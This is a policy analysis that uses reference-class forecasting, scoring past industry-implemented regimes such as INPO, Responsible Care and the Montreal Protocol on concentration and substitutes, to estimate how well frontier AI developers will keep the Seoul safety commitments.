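# Frontier AI's industry structure compared with past regimes that companies carried out, and what it implies for compliance with AI safety commitments

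## The Seoul commitments, the eight past regimes and the five features

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are voluntary promises about severe risks from frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Sixteen companies made them on 21 May 2024 at the AI Seoul Summit, which the United Kingdom and South Korea co-hosted, and four more joined in February 2025. The Seoul commitments, as they are usually called, include no penalties and name no inspector, so whether they reduce risk depends on what the companies do.

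International rules have depended on companies in this way before. In 1987 governments agreed to phase down gases that destroy the ozone layer, but chemical makers had to stop producing them. A treaty on oil pollution works only if tanker owners and captains follow it. Treaties, codes and pledges that companies carry out are industry-implemented regimes, and for several of them there are records of how far companies kept their promises. Comparing the frontier AI industry with the industries in those records gives a rough forecast of how far frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, will keep theirs. No published study appears to make this exact comparison, so the scores in it are new judgements. Each score comes with its scoring rule and evidence so that a reader who disagrees can change it.

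### Who signed, and what they promised

Nine of the first 16 signatories were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, xAI and Inflection AI. The other seven were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. The UK government listed all 16 in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), its press release for the summit's opening day. On 7 February 2025 four more names appeared on the UK government's page: Nvidia, which mainly designs chips; Magic, a Californian company working on automated coding; and the Chinese model developers MiniMax and 01.ai. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported the change the same day.

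The most concrete promise was that each company would publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, which opened in Paris on the following Monday. Read literally, this gave the four latecomers a weekend to meet a deadline the others had known about for almost nine months. A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. *Emerging practices in frontier AI safety frameworks*, by Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, divides the contents of these frameworks into three areas: identifying and assessing risks, mitigating them, and governance inside the company.

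The remaining promises fall into eight numbered clauses. To allow comparison with other industries, the table sorts them by what a company must do to keep them. A company meets a paper duty by adopting, publishing or reporting something, while a conduct duty requires it to change what it makes, releases, emits or sells. The table follows the wording in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, but the sorting is this report's own judgement.

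| Clause | What the company promises | Kind of duty |
|---|---|---|
| Opening paragraph | Publish a safety framework by the Paris summit | Paper |
| I | Assess a model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training | Conduct |
| II | Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, and explain them with examples | Paper |
| II, continued | Check whether a model has crossed a threshold or is close to one | Conduct |
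| III | Describe how it will choose and apply safeguards | Paper |
| IV | Write down what it will do when a model reaches a threshold | Paper |
| IV, continued | Develop or deploy no model whose risks it cannot keep below the thresholds | Conduct |
| V | Keep investing in its ability to do all this | Unclear: no amount, no test |
| VI | Adhere to clauses I to V, and assign roles and resources for doing so | Both |
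| VII | Be publicly transparent about how it carries out clauses I to VI | Paper |
| VIII | Explain how outsiders take part in assessing its risks and its adherence | Paper |

Clause I counts as a promise about conduct rather than paperwork, though this is arguable because an assessment produces a report. A company that promises to assess every model before deployment also promises not to release an unassessed model, which restricts what it sells. The promise by DNA synthesis firms to screen orders before shipping them counts as conduct for the same reason.

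The companies also affirm, before the numbered clauses, that they will follow current best practice. These practices include red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model do harm), protecting unreleased model weights from theft, and giving users a way to recognise AI-generated audio and images. Some of these would be conduct duties if the wording were tighter. The companies need only "work toward" information sharing.

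The most important commitment is in the second half of clause IV, where companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) calls this a strong pre-commitment that puts emergency prevention ahead of commercial pressure. It is strong on its own, but the surrounding clauses make it much weaker because the company chooses the threshold, runs or commissions the tests, and decides whether its safeguards suffice. Under the commitments, trusted outsiders, including home governments "as appropriate", should have a say in defining thresholds, but none of them has a veto. Companies may also revise their approach as the science develops, provided they explain the change publicly.

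How firmly clause IV binds a company therefore depends on how precisely the company writes its own framework. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation, nuclear power and similar industries. They concluded that vague commitments make it difficult to predict what a company will decide, or to determine afterwards whether it kept them. This complicates any count of compliance. Anyone can check that a framework exists, but checking whether a company followed it requires a framework specific enough to show what would violate it.

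Two further limits affect what outsiders can learn. First, Clause VII lets a company withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, a news report from the time, highlighted this exception but noted that companies should still share fuller details with governments or other trusted bodies. A government may therefore know of a breach that the public cannot see. Second, the commitments cover only models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. A signatory whose models trail the leaders, or which mostly sells hardware, may have no model to hold back and would then comply with the conduct clauses without effort.

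### Why begin with past cases

One way to forecast compliance is to study the companies' safety teams, finances and executives' statements. In the summit press release, senior figures from Amazon, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and other signatories endorsed the commitments. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, also welcomed them but said that other regulatory measures would have to accompany them.

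Psychologists call this way of forecasting the inside view, and it has a poor record. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, retells a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who helped a team write a new school curriculum in Israel. Each member estimated how long the work would take, and the estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. When asked how similar teams had fared, the team's curriculum expert recalled that about 40 percent had never finished and the rest had needed seven to ten years. He saw no reason to think this team was better. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

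The expert's second answer was the outside view, a forecast based on the results of similar ventures and made before looking at the details of the present one. Flyvbjerg gives two reasons why it tends to be more accurate. People are sincerely too optimistic about their own plans, and they sometimes misrepresent those plans to win approval. Both could apply to a safety pledge. An executive may honestly underestimate the commercial pressure that a finished model will create, or may sign because signing is easy and might delay legislation. A forecaster can use past cases without knowing which explanation applies.

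AI may turn out to be unlike anything before it, but people say that of most things they plan. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, a paper on decisions in organisations, describes a strong tendency to treat each problem as unique and to neglect the statistics of the past. Flyvbjerg does accept that comparable cases are harder to choose when a technology is new and unfamiliar, and that history may fail to predict outcomes more extreme than any on record.

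His method, reference class forecasting, has three steps:

1. Find a class of similar past cases, broad enough to yield statistics and narrow enough to be comparable.
2. Establish how the outcomes in that class were distributed.
3. Place the new case within that distribution.

For the Seoul commitments, the reference class is a panel of eight past regimes, the outcomes are their compliance rates, and five features of each industry indicate where frontier AI falls among them. This only loosely follows Flyvbjerg's method. He worked on transport projects, which governments have built in large numbers, and his reviews of past forecasts covered several hundred of them. Eight regimes are too few to form a distribution in his sense, but they give a range and some reason to look at one end of it rather than the other.

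A second difficulty is that any case belongs to many classes. The Seoul commitments are promises by technology companies, promises about catastrophic risk, and promises made in front of governments at a summit. Each description would lead to different precedents and probably a different forecast. Scoring the industries on stated features does not remove this problem, but it lets readers see and dispute the basis for comparison.

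### The panel

A regime qualified for the panel if its industry was well known, its promise was specific enough to check, and somebody had measured the outcome. The panel also had to include failures, because a set of famous successes would make any new pledge look promising. It therefore includes European carmakers, which missed their target, as well as chipmakers, which beat theirs. Requiring a measured outcome probably biases the panel, because it excludes regimes that nobody managed to monitor, and those may well have done worse.

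Two of the eight regimes are treaties. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 committed governments to cut production and use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, so CFC makers had to produce less and eventually stop. The oil rules of MARPOL, the international convention on pollution from ships, deal with tankers that washed out their tanks with seawater and pumped the oily mixture overboard. Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, describes two separate strategies within these rules. One limits how much oil a captain may discharge. The other requires owners to install equipment, such as ballast tanks that never hold cargo, so that there is less oily water to discharge.

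The panel has nine rows for eight regimes because the tanker equipment rules and discharge limits count separately. *Regime design matters* (Mitchell, 1994) reported far higher compliance with the equipment rules than with the discharge limits, although both applied to the same countries over the same period and both gave owners strong economic reasons to cheat. This is a problem for any attempt to infer compliance from the character of an industry, since one industry produced two quite different results. The comparison can account for the difference only because some features, especially cost and observability, depend on the promise as much as on the industry, so the two tanker rows can score differently.

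The World Health Organization's code on marketing breast-milk substitutes falls between a treaty and a pledge. WHO member states adopted it in May 1981 by 118 votes to one. According to EBSCO's *World Health Organization Adopts a Code on Breast-Milk Substitutes*, the code bans promoting infant formula to the general public, restricts free samples, and forbids companies from rewarding doctors for recommending their products. Formula makers complained that the code went too far.

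The other five regimes are the work of industries themselves, though often with a government close by:

- American nuclear plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. It inspects its members' plants, and members are expected to put right what the inspectors find.
- Responsible Care is a programme of the chemical industry that began in Canada in 1985. Member companies promise to make, move and handle chemicals more safely and with less pollution.
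- The World Semiconductor Council, a body of chipmakers' associations, announced in April 1999 that its members would cut emissions of perfluorocarbons (PFCs), potent greenhouse gases that chip factories use. The goal, as EPA's *International Activities*, a page from the US Environmental Protection Agency, records it, was a level at least 10 percent below that of 1995 by the end of 2010.
- European carmakers agreed in 1998 to bring the average carbon dioxide emissions of their new cars down to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008.
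- Five firms that make synthetic DNA to order agreed in November 2009 to screen every gene order, and every customer, for signs of danger. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium's *World’s Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* also has them keeping records for at least eight years and reserving the right to refuse an order.

These regimes differ in legal force, which none of the five features measures directly. States turn treaties into law and can prosecute, whereas a trade association can at most expel a member. The carmakers' pledge was somewhere in between, because the European Commission made clear in *Commission Recommendation of 5 February 1999 on the reduction of CO2 emissions* (1999) that it intended to propose legislation if the industry fell short. The Seoul commitments began at the voluntary end of this range. Readers who think law matters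 more than anything about the industry can set aside the Montreal row and the two tanker rows and use the remaining six.

### The five features and the scale

The features are these:

- Producer concentration is the degree to which a few companies account for most of the industry's output.
- Availability of substitutes is the ease with which a company can turn to a safer product or process that serves the same purpose.
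- Cost of compliance is what keeping the promise takes out of a company's profits, after any savings.
- Observability is how readily an outsider can tell whether a company has kept the promise.
- Pace of technical change is how fast the product and its risks move on while the rules stay as they were.

Each row gets a score from 1 (hinders compliance most) to 5 (favours it most) on each feature. An expensive promise therefore gets a low score for cost, and a fast-moving technology gets a low score for pace.

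Two of the five features have a clear precedent in a case Mitchell wrote for students in 1995. He asked them to predict which tanker rule owners would obey by considering, among other things, whether compliance was cheap and whether it was easy to monitor. He also asked whether industry supported the rule, how many opportunities there were to break it, and whether states were able and willing to punish violators. These other questions are good, but they mostly concern the design of a rule and the governments behind it, whereas the purpose here is to find out how much can be learned from the industry and its promises.

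Past industries are scored as they stood when their regime began. Scoring them with hindsight would be circular, because a regime that works tends to make substitutes cheaper and monitoring better, so an industry would look favourable to compliance partly because it had complied. Frontier AI is scored twice, as of May 2024 and as of late 2026. The May 2024 scores give a forecast for the Seoul commitments that can be checked against the companies' record. The late 2026 scores apply to newer promises.

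The scores cover only conduct duties. Almost any industry can produce a document, so scores for paper duties would nearly all be high and would barely distinguish tankers from chip factories. A forecast based on these scores therefore applies to clauses I and IV of the Seoul commitments, but hardly at all to the promise to publish a framework.

### Compliance rates, and compliance without effect

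The compliance rate is the share of companies under a duty that met it. If ten companies promise to stop selling a product and seven stop, the rate is 70 percent.

That works when each company has made its own promise. The carmakers and the chipmakers instead promised results for their whole industries, so their compliance rate is the share of the promised change that they achieved. DieselNet's *EU* page on the carmakers' agreement gives the starting point as 186 grams per kilometre in 1995, so reaching the target of 140 grams required a cut of 46 grams. If the average had fallen only to 163 grams by the deadline, the industry would have delivered 23 of the 46 grams, a compliance rate of 50 percent.

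The rate is capped at 100 percent, even when an industry exceeds its goal. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Global Semiconductor Industry Exceeds Goal to Reduce Greenhouse Gases* (2011) reported a 32 percent fall in PFC emissions, against a goal of 10 percent. Without the cap, that result would enter the panel as 320 percent and outweigh all the others, though it may mean only that the goal was easy.

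The two versions of the rate measure slightly different things, so averaging them takes some care. For individual promises, a rate of 50 percent means that half the companies broke their word. For a collective target, it means that the industry as a whole missed by half, without showing which companies were to blame. EPA's *PFC Emission Reduction Partnership for the Semiconductor Industry* (2002) describes the chipmakers' target as a goal for the industry association, not for any one company. A chipmaker could have done nothing while its competitors cut emissions enough to meet the target. The Seoul commitments are promises by individual companies, so the first version applies to them.

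Neither version measures effect, meaning how much a promise changed what companies did. A company can keep a promise without changing what it does. When the 16 companies agreed in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had detailed policies of that kind, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. All three could count as compliant on publication from the first day, but little of that compliance can be credited to the commitments. The same can happen with conduct, because a developer that sets its risk threshold far above anything its models can do will comply with clause IV for years without holding a model back.

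Companies can also miss a target while still making progress towards it. In the carmakers' example, an average of 163 grams would clearly have missed the target, but new cars would still have emitted about 12 percent less per kilometre than in 1995. Some of that fall might have come from fuel prices or from engines already in development. To estimate how much of it the agreement caused, one would need to know what carmakers would have built without the agreement, which a compliance rate does not show.

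## Producer concentration

A rule that binds four companies should be easier to uphold than one that binds four hundred. The argument goes back to the economist Mancur Olson, who asked in 1965 why anyone contributes to a benefit that everyone receives regardless, such as an industry's good name. King and Lenox summarise his answer in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). Large groups need sanctions to stop free riding, or enjoying the benefit while others provide it. In a small group, one or two members may value the benefit enough to contribute more than their share.

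In a hypothetical industry, a safety measure costs a company $10 million and saves the industry as a whole $30 million by making an accident less likely. Companies share the savings in proportion to their market shares. A company with half the market gains $15 million and will take the measure even if no other company does, while one with 5 percent gains $1.5 million and will leave it to others. A company acts alone when its share of the savings exceeds its own cost. In this example, that requires more than a third of the market, so at most two companies can meet the condition.

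Concentration also changes the effect of cheating and how competitors respond to it. If one of four equally sized companies ignores a rule, a quarter of the industry's output escapes the rule, and the other three probably watch the company closely enough to notice. They can complain to a government, shame the company publicly or threaten to drop the rule themselves. If one of 400 equally sized companies cheats, only 0.25% of output escapes the rule, and no competitor gains much by pursuing the violation.

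Having so few companies can also undermine a rule. If one of four companies defects, it does a lot of damage, and the rule collapses if the others respond by abandoning it. A small group may also find it easier to weaken a rule together. A laxer rule benefits the whole industry, so Olson's logic applies to lobbying as much as to restraint. Four chief executives can agree on a lenient interpretation in one meeting.

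Researchers have tested Olson's theory many times, but King and Lenox say the results conflict. A high concentration score is therefore only a weak reason to expect compliance.

### Measuring concentration

One simple measure of concentration is the smallest number of companies that together make 80 percent of an industry's output. Economists more often use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of each company's market share in percent. It ranges from almost zero, for an industry of many tiny companies, to 10,000 for a monopoly.

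In an industry with shares of 40, 30, 20, 5 and 5 percent, three companies make 80 percent of output, and the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 25 + 25 = 2,950. If one company has 60 percent and eight others have 5 percent each, it takes five companies to reach 80 percent, but the index is higher, at 3,600 + 200 = 3,800, because squaring the shares gives most of the weight to the largest company. The index is therefore better for identifying industries where one company is big enough to act alone, while the number of companies needed to reach 80 percent is better for showing how many have to trust each other.

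An industry scores 5 if five or fewer companies produce over 90 percent of output, 3 if about twenty companies share it, and 1 if there are hundreds and none dominates. Scores of 2 and 4 are for industries in between. An industry that scores 5 has a Herfindahl-Hirschman index above 1,620, which is what five companies with 18 percent each would contribute. Twenty equal companies give an index of 500, and 300 equal companies give 33.

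### INPO: inspection by one's peers

According to Wallace (2011), in *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)*, industry leaders set up INPO within six months of the accident at Three Mile Island. Wallace, a former executive of the nuclear operator Constellation Energy, writes that the accident also hurt companies that had no part in it: the industry cancelled 100 planned plants, and no new one received a licence for 32 years.

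Every organisation with a licence to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States belongs to INPO. It has 22 members, according to the chapter it contributed to the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) of the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). An earlier INPO account, in the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, gave 27.

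INPO inspects each plant about every two years. The larger inspections bring in 18 to 25 specialists, some on loan from other utilities, who observe the plant at work and put its control-room crews through simulated emergencies. They judge the plant against INPO's own standards, which often go beyond federal rules. They then rate it from 1 to 5 and present the results to the company's chief executive in person.

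INPO never makes its marks public, but the industry's collective insurer sees them because members have told INPO to share their evaluation reports with it. The results affect members' premiums. If a company does not respond to criticism, INPO's chief executive raises the matter with the company's chief executive and then, if necessary, with its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership.

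The federal regulator, the NRC, backs up INPO's oversight. If INPO learns that a plant has broken a federal rule and the company has not reported it, INPO makes sure that the NRC finds out. King and Lenox report that INPO has twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of these cases.

INPO acquired this authority after its founding. Wallace says that some members challenged INPO during its first five years, and that a review by senior executives left it with more power. He also reports that between the 1980s and 2011, a typical plant's output rose from 63 to 91 percent of its maximum, and its automatic emergency shutdowns fell from seven a year to none. These improvements cannot all be attributed to INPO, since federal regulation continued throughout and a plant earns more when it runs without interruption.

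The formal duty under INPO is to join and accept inspection. All 22 licence holders have done so, so the compliance rate is 100 percent, with little uncertainty.

The conduct duty is to fix what the inspectors find, but the numerator of the compliance rate is confidential. The best public substitute is the annual assessment by the regulator, the NRC. For 2025, it placed 90 of 95 reactors (95 percent) in the top of five categories, according to NucNet, a nuclear news service. The other five were in the second category, with one or two problems of low safety significance to resolve.

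Those five reactors belong to four of the 22 operators, so if any reactor outside the top category counts as a breach, the compliance rate is lower by company, at 82 percent (18 of 22). If minor problems do not count as breaches, all 22 companies complied. A working figure of 95 percent, with a range from 82 to 100, seems fair for INPO today.

This compliance rate has two weaknesses as a guide to the Seoul commitments. The regulator tests compliance with federal rules, and INPO asks for more than those rules require, so the rate may overstate compliance with INPO's standards. It also describes a scheme that has had more than four decades to mature. A rate from about 1984, when members had only recently stopped contesting INPO's authority, would be a better comparison for a pledge made in 2024, and it would probably be lower.

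### Responsible Care: a promise without an inspector

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed an estimated 3,000 to 16,000 people, according to von Knebel's *Responsible Care & Security Code (ACC)*, a case study written to draw lessons for AI standards. A leak at another Union Carbide plant, in West Virginia, followed a year later. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent.

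The American trade association adopted Responsible Care in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. This fits Nash's finding, from a survey of trade associations' environmental codes, that associations impose such codes where citizens and government think an industry is unsafe or cannot control itself.

Members accepted ten principles and six codes containing over 100 management practices, but the codes set no targets for results. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, and King and Lenox point out that a company could satisfy it by using less office paper. Each member graded its own progress once a year, on a six-point scale from taking no action to reassessing practices already in place, and nobody checked the grades. A board member of the association described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". By the early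 2000s, the association had not expelled any company for failing to comply.

Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, had already identified collective-action problems in this scheme. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, names two weaknesses of such schemes besides free riding. One is adverse selection, where bad performers may join to hide among good ones. The other is moral hazard, where companies may relax after joining because nobody can see how hard they are trying.

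King and Lenox tested for both. Their data came from a federal register in which American factories report releases of toxic chemicals, and covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted releases of 246 chemicals by toxicity. For each year and branch of the industry, they then estimated what a facility of a given size would normally emit and scored each facility by how far it was above or below that level, which let them compare plants of different sizes.

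In 1990, 130 of the firms, or about 9 percent, took part in Responsible Care, and they owned roughly a third of the facilities. As Olson's theory would predict, large firms were more likely to join, as were firms with well-known names. (King and Lenox measured fame by asking business students which companies they recognised.) But firms that polluted more than others of their kind were also more likely to join, which is consistent with adverse selection.

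Members then improved no faster than non-members. In a standard regression, their performance relative to the rest of the industry improved more slowly, and the difference was statistically significant. In a stricter regression, which compares each firm with itself over time, members still improved more slowly, but the difference was not statistically significant. King and Lenox therefore hesitate to say that the programme did harm, but are more confident that it gave members no advantage over non-members.

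These results call for caution because the models explain only about 5 to 7 percent of the variation in improvement. Members may also have reported emissions more carefully than others, which would have made them look dirtier. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so slower improvement by members did not mean no improvement.

The rate of compliance with paperwork duties is close to 100 percent, but this means little because companies had to adopt the codes to be members. All 130 members had done so. The number that filed honest self-assessments on time is unknown.

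A conduct rate is much harder to derive because the codes set no emissions level for companies to meet. One way to estimate it is to compare members with non-members. King and Lenox estimated how much faster emissions fell after 1990 than before. In their standard firm-level model, the annual rate of decline rose by 10.8 percentage points for non-members and only 1.7 for members. Dividing the members' figure by the non-members' gives 16 percent. The same calculation gives 9 percent in their stricter firm-level model, and 44 and 55 percent in their two facility-level models.

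The four average about 30 percent, which can serve as a working figure, with a range of 9 to 55 percent. King and Lenox did not do this division themselves, and the result measures effect more than compliance. Other readings of the duty would give very different rates. If any reduction counts, most members probably complied, but if members had to make faster reductions than companies that had promised nothing, the rate is zero. This is the least reliable of the rates for these two regimes.

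The association later tried to add the missing inspections. From 1996 it offered a voluntary review of members' management systems, and about 60 percent took part, but it did not routinely publish the results. In 2003 it required members to get outside certification within two years or face removal, though they could still choose their own auditors. Von Knebel cites a 2019 study that found no statistically discernible effect of certification on emissions, so outside auditing does not seem to have been enough.

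### Whether concentration explains INPO

INPO's smaller membership doesn't clearly explain why it worked and Responsible Care failed. King and Lenox list the number of companies among the differences between the two, but 22 operators are hardly a tight oligopoly, and there were probably more in 1979, since membership has fallen. Nuclear power also had more producers than European car-making, where the industry missed its target.

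Another explanation, which seems insufficient on its own, is that one company's accident endangers all the others. INPO gives this as the reason for its members' continuing support. But chemical companies were also exposed to each other's accidents. When Dow's Canadian subsidiary surveyed the public in the early 1980s, people within six kilometres of its plants had opinions about Dow itself, while those further away judged it by the industry's reputation. If this shared exposure were enough, Responsible Care should have done better.

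The exposure was probably greater in nuclear power, where every company ran the same kind of plant under one regulator. A chemical company might make fertiliser, paint or plastics, and a pesticide leak at one company would not obviously shut another's paint factory. King and Lenox add that the chemical industry was protecting its reputation rather than a resource it used directly, as fishermen use a fishery. An association can defend a reputation by changing public opinion, even if its members' emissions stay the same.

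The nuclear and chemical regimes differed most in what happened to companies that did badly. INPO's inspectors went inside nuclear plants, and the insurer and the regulator could act on what they found. Joseph Rees, a scholar cited by King and Lenox, called the regulator a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Chemical companies also had a financial incentive, because some insurers gave discounts of up to 30 percent for carrying out Responsible Care. But until outside auditors arrived, the evidence that a company had carried it out came largely from the company itself.

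On this evidence, shared exposure better explains why companies set up such schemes than whether they comply with them. Inspection backed by somebody with power over the company seems to matter more for compliance. Concentration may have helped INPO indirectly, because it is easier to inspect every company and gather all the chief executives in one room when there are only a few dozen. Weak competition may have helped too, because utilities that rarely competed for customers had less to lose by sharing their mistakes. Two cases are too few to tell how much each of these factors mattered.

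Governments can also deliberately expose companies to the consequences of one another's safety failures. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill argued that the oil industry had to transform its safety culture to earn access to federal energy resources. If access depends on the whole industry's safety culture, each company that needs it has reason to care how its competitors behave.

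### Frontier AI in 2024 and 2026

In May 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had the most capable models, and Meta was not far behind with models whose weights anyone could download. The same three companies lead in late 2026, but the group behind them has grown. Meta, xAI and several Chinese developers now follow at varying distances, bringing the total to perhaps ten companies. Some of these followers never signed the Seoul commitments.

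Market shares would be better evidence than a count of companies, but they depend on how one measures output. Revenue probably overstates concentration, because a model that people download for free earns its developer little. Measuring use would include those downloaded models, but nobody sees all the copies running on other people's machines. Computing power is a poor measure because cloud companies rent theirs out, so the owner of the chips is often not the company that trains the model.

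The scores are therefore based on the number of developers. Frontier AI gets a 4 at both dates because a 5 would require evidence that five or fewer companies have over 90 percent of output, and the number of developers is not evidence of their shares. If three developers split 90 percent of the market equally, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index would be at least 2,700 and the score would rise to 5. If the followers have taken a large share by 2026, a 3 would be defensible for that year.

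Signatories to the Seoul commitments are the wrong population for this score, because many of the 20 companies have no model near the frontier. Counting them all would suggest a score of 3. The choice of population also affects the compliance rate. If the three leaders all released models they had promised to hold back and the other 17 signatories kept their word, the rate would be 85 percent, even though none of the most capable models had been held back. A rate for the leaders alone would be too sensitive, since one company's decision would move it by 33 points.

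Frontier AI has few developers, which by Olson's argument should make cooperation easier, but it lacks much of what seems to have made INPO work. Unlike the nuclear utilities, frontier developers compete directly for customers, and the Seoul commitments set up no inspector and no penalties. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) also draws lessons from nuclear power for voluntary safety schemes.

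### Scores

The ranges in the table show how far a reader could reasonably move a score. Only the INPO and Responsible Care scores are based on counts of companies or members. Scores for the other past regimes are provisional and based on the general structure of their industries.

| Row | Score | Range | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 4 | 3–5 | A small group of large chemical companies, led by DuPont, made most CFCs |
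| Tanker equipment rules | 1 | 1–2 | Hundreds of shipowners, none of them dominant |
| Tanker discharge limits | 1 | 1–2 | The same shipowners |
| Breast-milk substitutes code | 4 | 3–5 | A few multinationals led the market, Nestlé above all |
| INPO | 2 | 2–3 | 22 members now, 27 earlier and probably more in 1979 |
| Responsible Care | 1 | 1–2 | About 1,500 American firms, of which 130 took part in 1990 |
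| Chipmakers' PFC goal | 3 | 2–4 | Probably twenty to thirty large manufacturers made most chips |
| European carmakers' agreement | 4 | 3–4 | About a dozen manufacturers, the largest half of which sold most cars |
| DNA synthesis screening | 4 | 3–5 | Five leading firms founded the scheme, alongside many smaller rivals |
| Frontier AI, May 2024 | 4 | 4–5 | Three leading developers, with Meta close behind |
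| Frontier AI, late 2026 | 4 | 3–5 | The same three leaders, with perhaps seven followers |

Responsible Care is the hardest of the past regimes to score. Von Knebel reports that the American association now has over 130 members, which account for 85 to 90 percent of the country's chemical production. This might justify a score of 2 today.

The panel is only modest evidence that concentration predicts compliance. Both tanker rows score 1, so concentration cannot explain the gap in their compliance. European carmakers score higher than chipmakers but did worse against their target. Frontier AI scores 4, the same as the carmakers, so its score is not a reason to expect success.

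## Availability of substitutes

Substitutes can make a rule easier or harder to obey, depending on who sells them. A company can obey a rule and stay in business if it can replace the restricted practice with something else that earns money. The score measures this kind of substitute. An industry scores 5 if an equally profitable alternative is already on sale, 3 if the alternative is partial or more expensive, and 1 if there is none.

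A substitute for the company's product has the opposite effect when an outsider sells it, because customers can leave. American makers of CFCs lost business this way in the 1970s, when public pressure and then regulation drove CFCs out of spray cans in the United States while European makers kept selling theirs. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) puts the Americans' loss at an estimated 20 percent of the world market. For frontier AI, the outsiders are mainly developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The score leaves out such competition because the competition affects compliance through the cost of keeping a promise.

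### How DuPont came to support a ban on its own product

In the mid-1970s DuPont had nearly a quarter of the world's CFC production capacity. It resisted restrictions for a decade and then supported them, and much of that change depended on whether it had a substitute to sell.

The dispute began in 1974, when two chemists suggested that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer. DuPont promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat. It also warned that CFC-related industries contributed $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed 200,000 people. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a consumer goods company, announced that it would drop CFCs from its spray cans. Other companies followed, putting up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Federal agencies then proposed to end nonessential uses of CFCs in aerosols, and DuPont complained that their schedule left it without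 a short-term replacement.

DuPont identified a gas called HFC-134a as a replacement for CFCs in 1976 and patented a process for making it in 1980, according to Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site. But all its candidates were either too toxic or too costly, and it stopped funding the research in the early 1980s, when new scientific reports made the threat from CFCs look smaller. Richard Heckert, later its chairman, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive". Customers had no reason to switch while CFCs remained legal and cheap.

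In 1985 British scientists discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica. The following year DuPont's scientists concluded that growing CFC production would significantly reduce ozone under almost every scenario they tried. The company also expected strict American rules unless the industry acted first. In September 1986 it publicly supported international limits.

Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the commercial case for this was strong. CFCs had earned DuPont little since the late 1970s, and their price had not risen in real terms for more than a decade. The company expected replacements to sell for five to ten times as much. Few competitors could make them, since each replacement required sophisticated engineering and hundreds of millions of dollars in investment. Buyers would probably accept the higher price, because the gas was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. But the replacements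 had no market yet, and only governments could create one by taking the cheaper CFCs off the market.

DuPont's substitutes for CFCs became profitable because a treaty bound its competitors too. A voluntary pledge could not have done this, because if DuPont alone had switched to the more expensive gases, its customers could have bought CFCs from another company.

DuPont's support had limits. Smith (1998) says the company lobbied between 1986 and 1988 for a quick and binding agreement. Yet when 46 nations adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, a DuPont spokeswoman said treaty-imposed cuts were unnecessary. She said alternatives were five to seven years away and would cost two to five times as much as CFCs (Los Angeles Times, *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*). Greenpeace's critical case study *Du Pont* quotes a letter of 4 March 1988 in which Heckert told senators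 that the evidence did not point to a need for dramatic reductions.

Later that month an international panel of scientists reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. Within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs entirely. Its executives said that nobody had discussed the financial effects, but Maxwell and Briscoe think the company had made the decision in 1986, when it moved decisively towards substitutes. Both accounts could be partly true, since the panel's report may have determined when DuPont acted, while the substitutes made stopping affordable.

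### The uses that were hard to replace

By March 1988 DuPont was selling CFC substitutes for making foam food packaging and cleaning electronic circuits. A month later, packaging companies agreed to switch, and their spokesman expected only a slight extra cost, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*.

Air conditioning was harder. DuPont warned that people might have to redesign airtight buildings to let in breezes if no alternative was ready in time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. An early United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) paper reported that nobody was yet testing a substitute for low-temperature refrigeration. Companies with billions of dollars' worth of existing equipment also worried about where they would get gas to service it.

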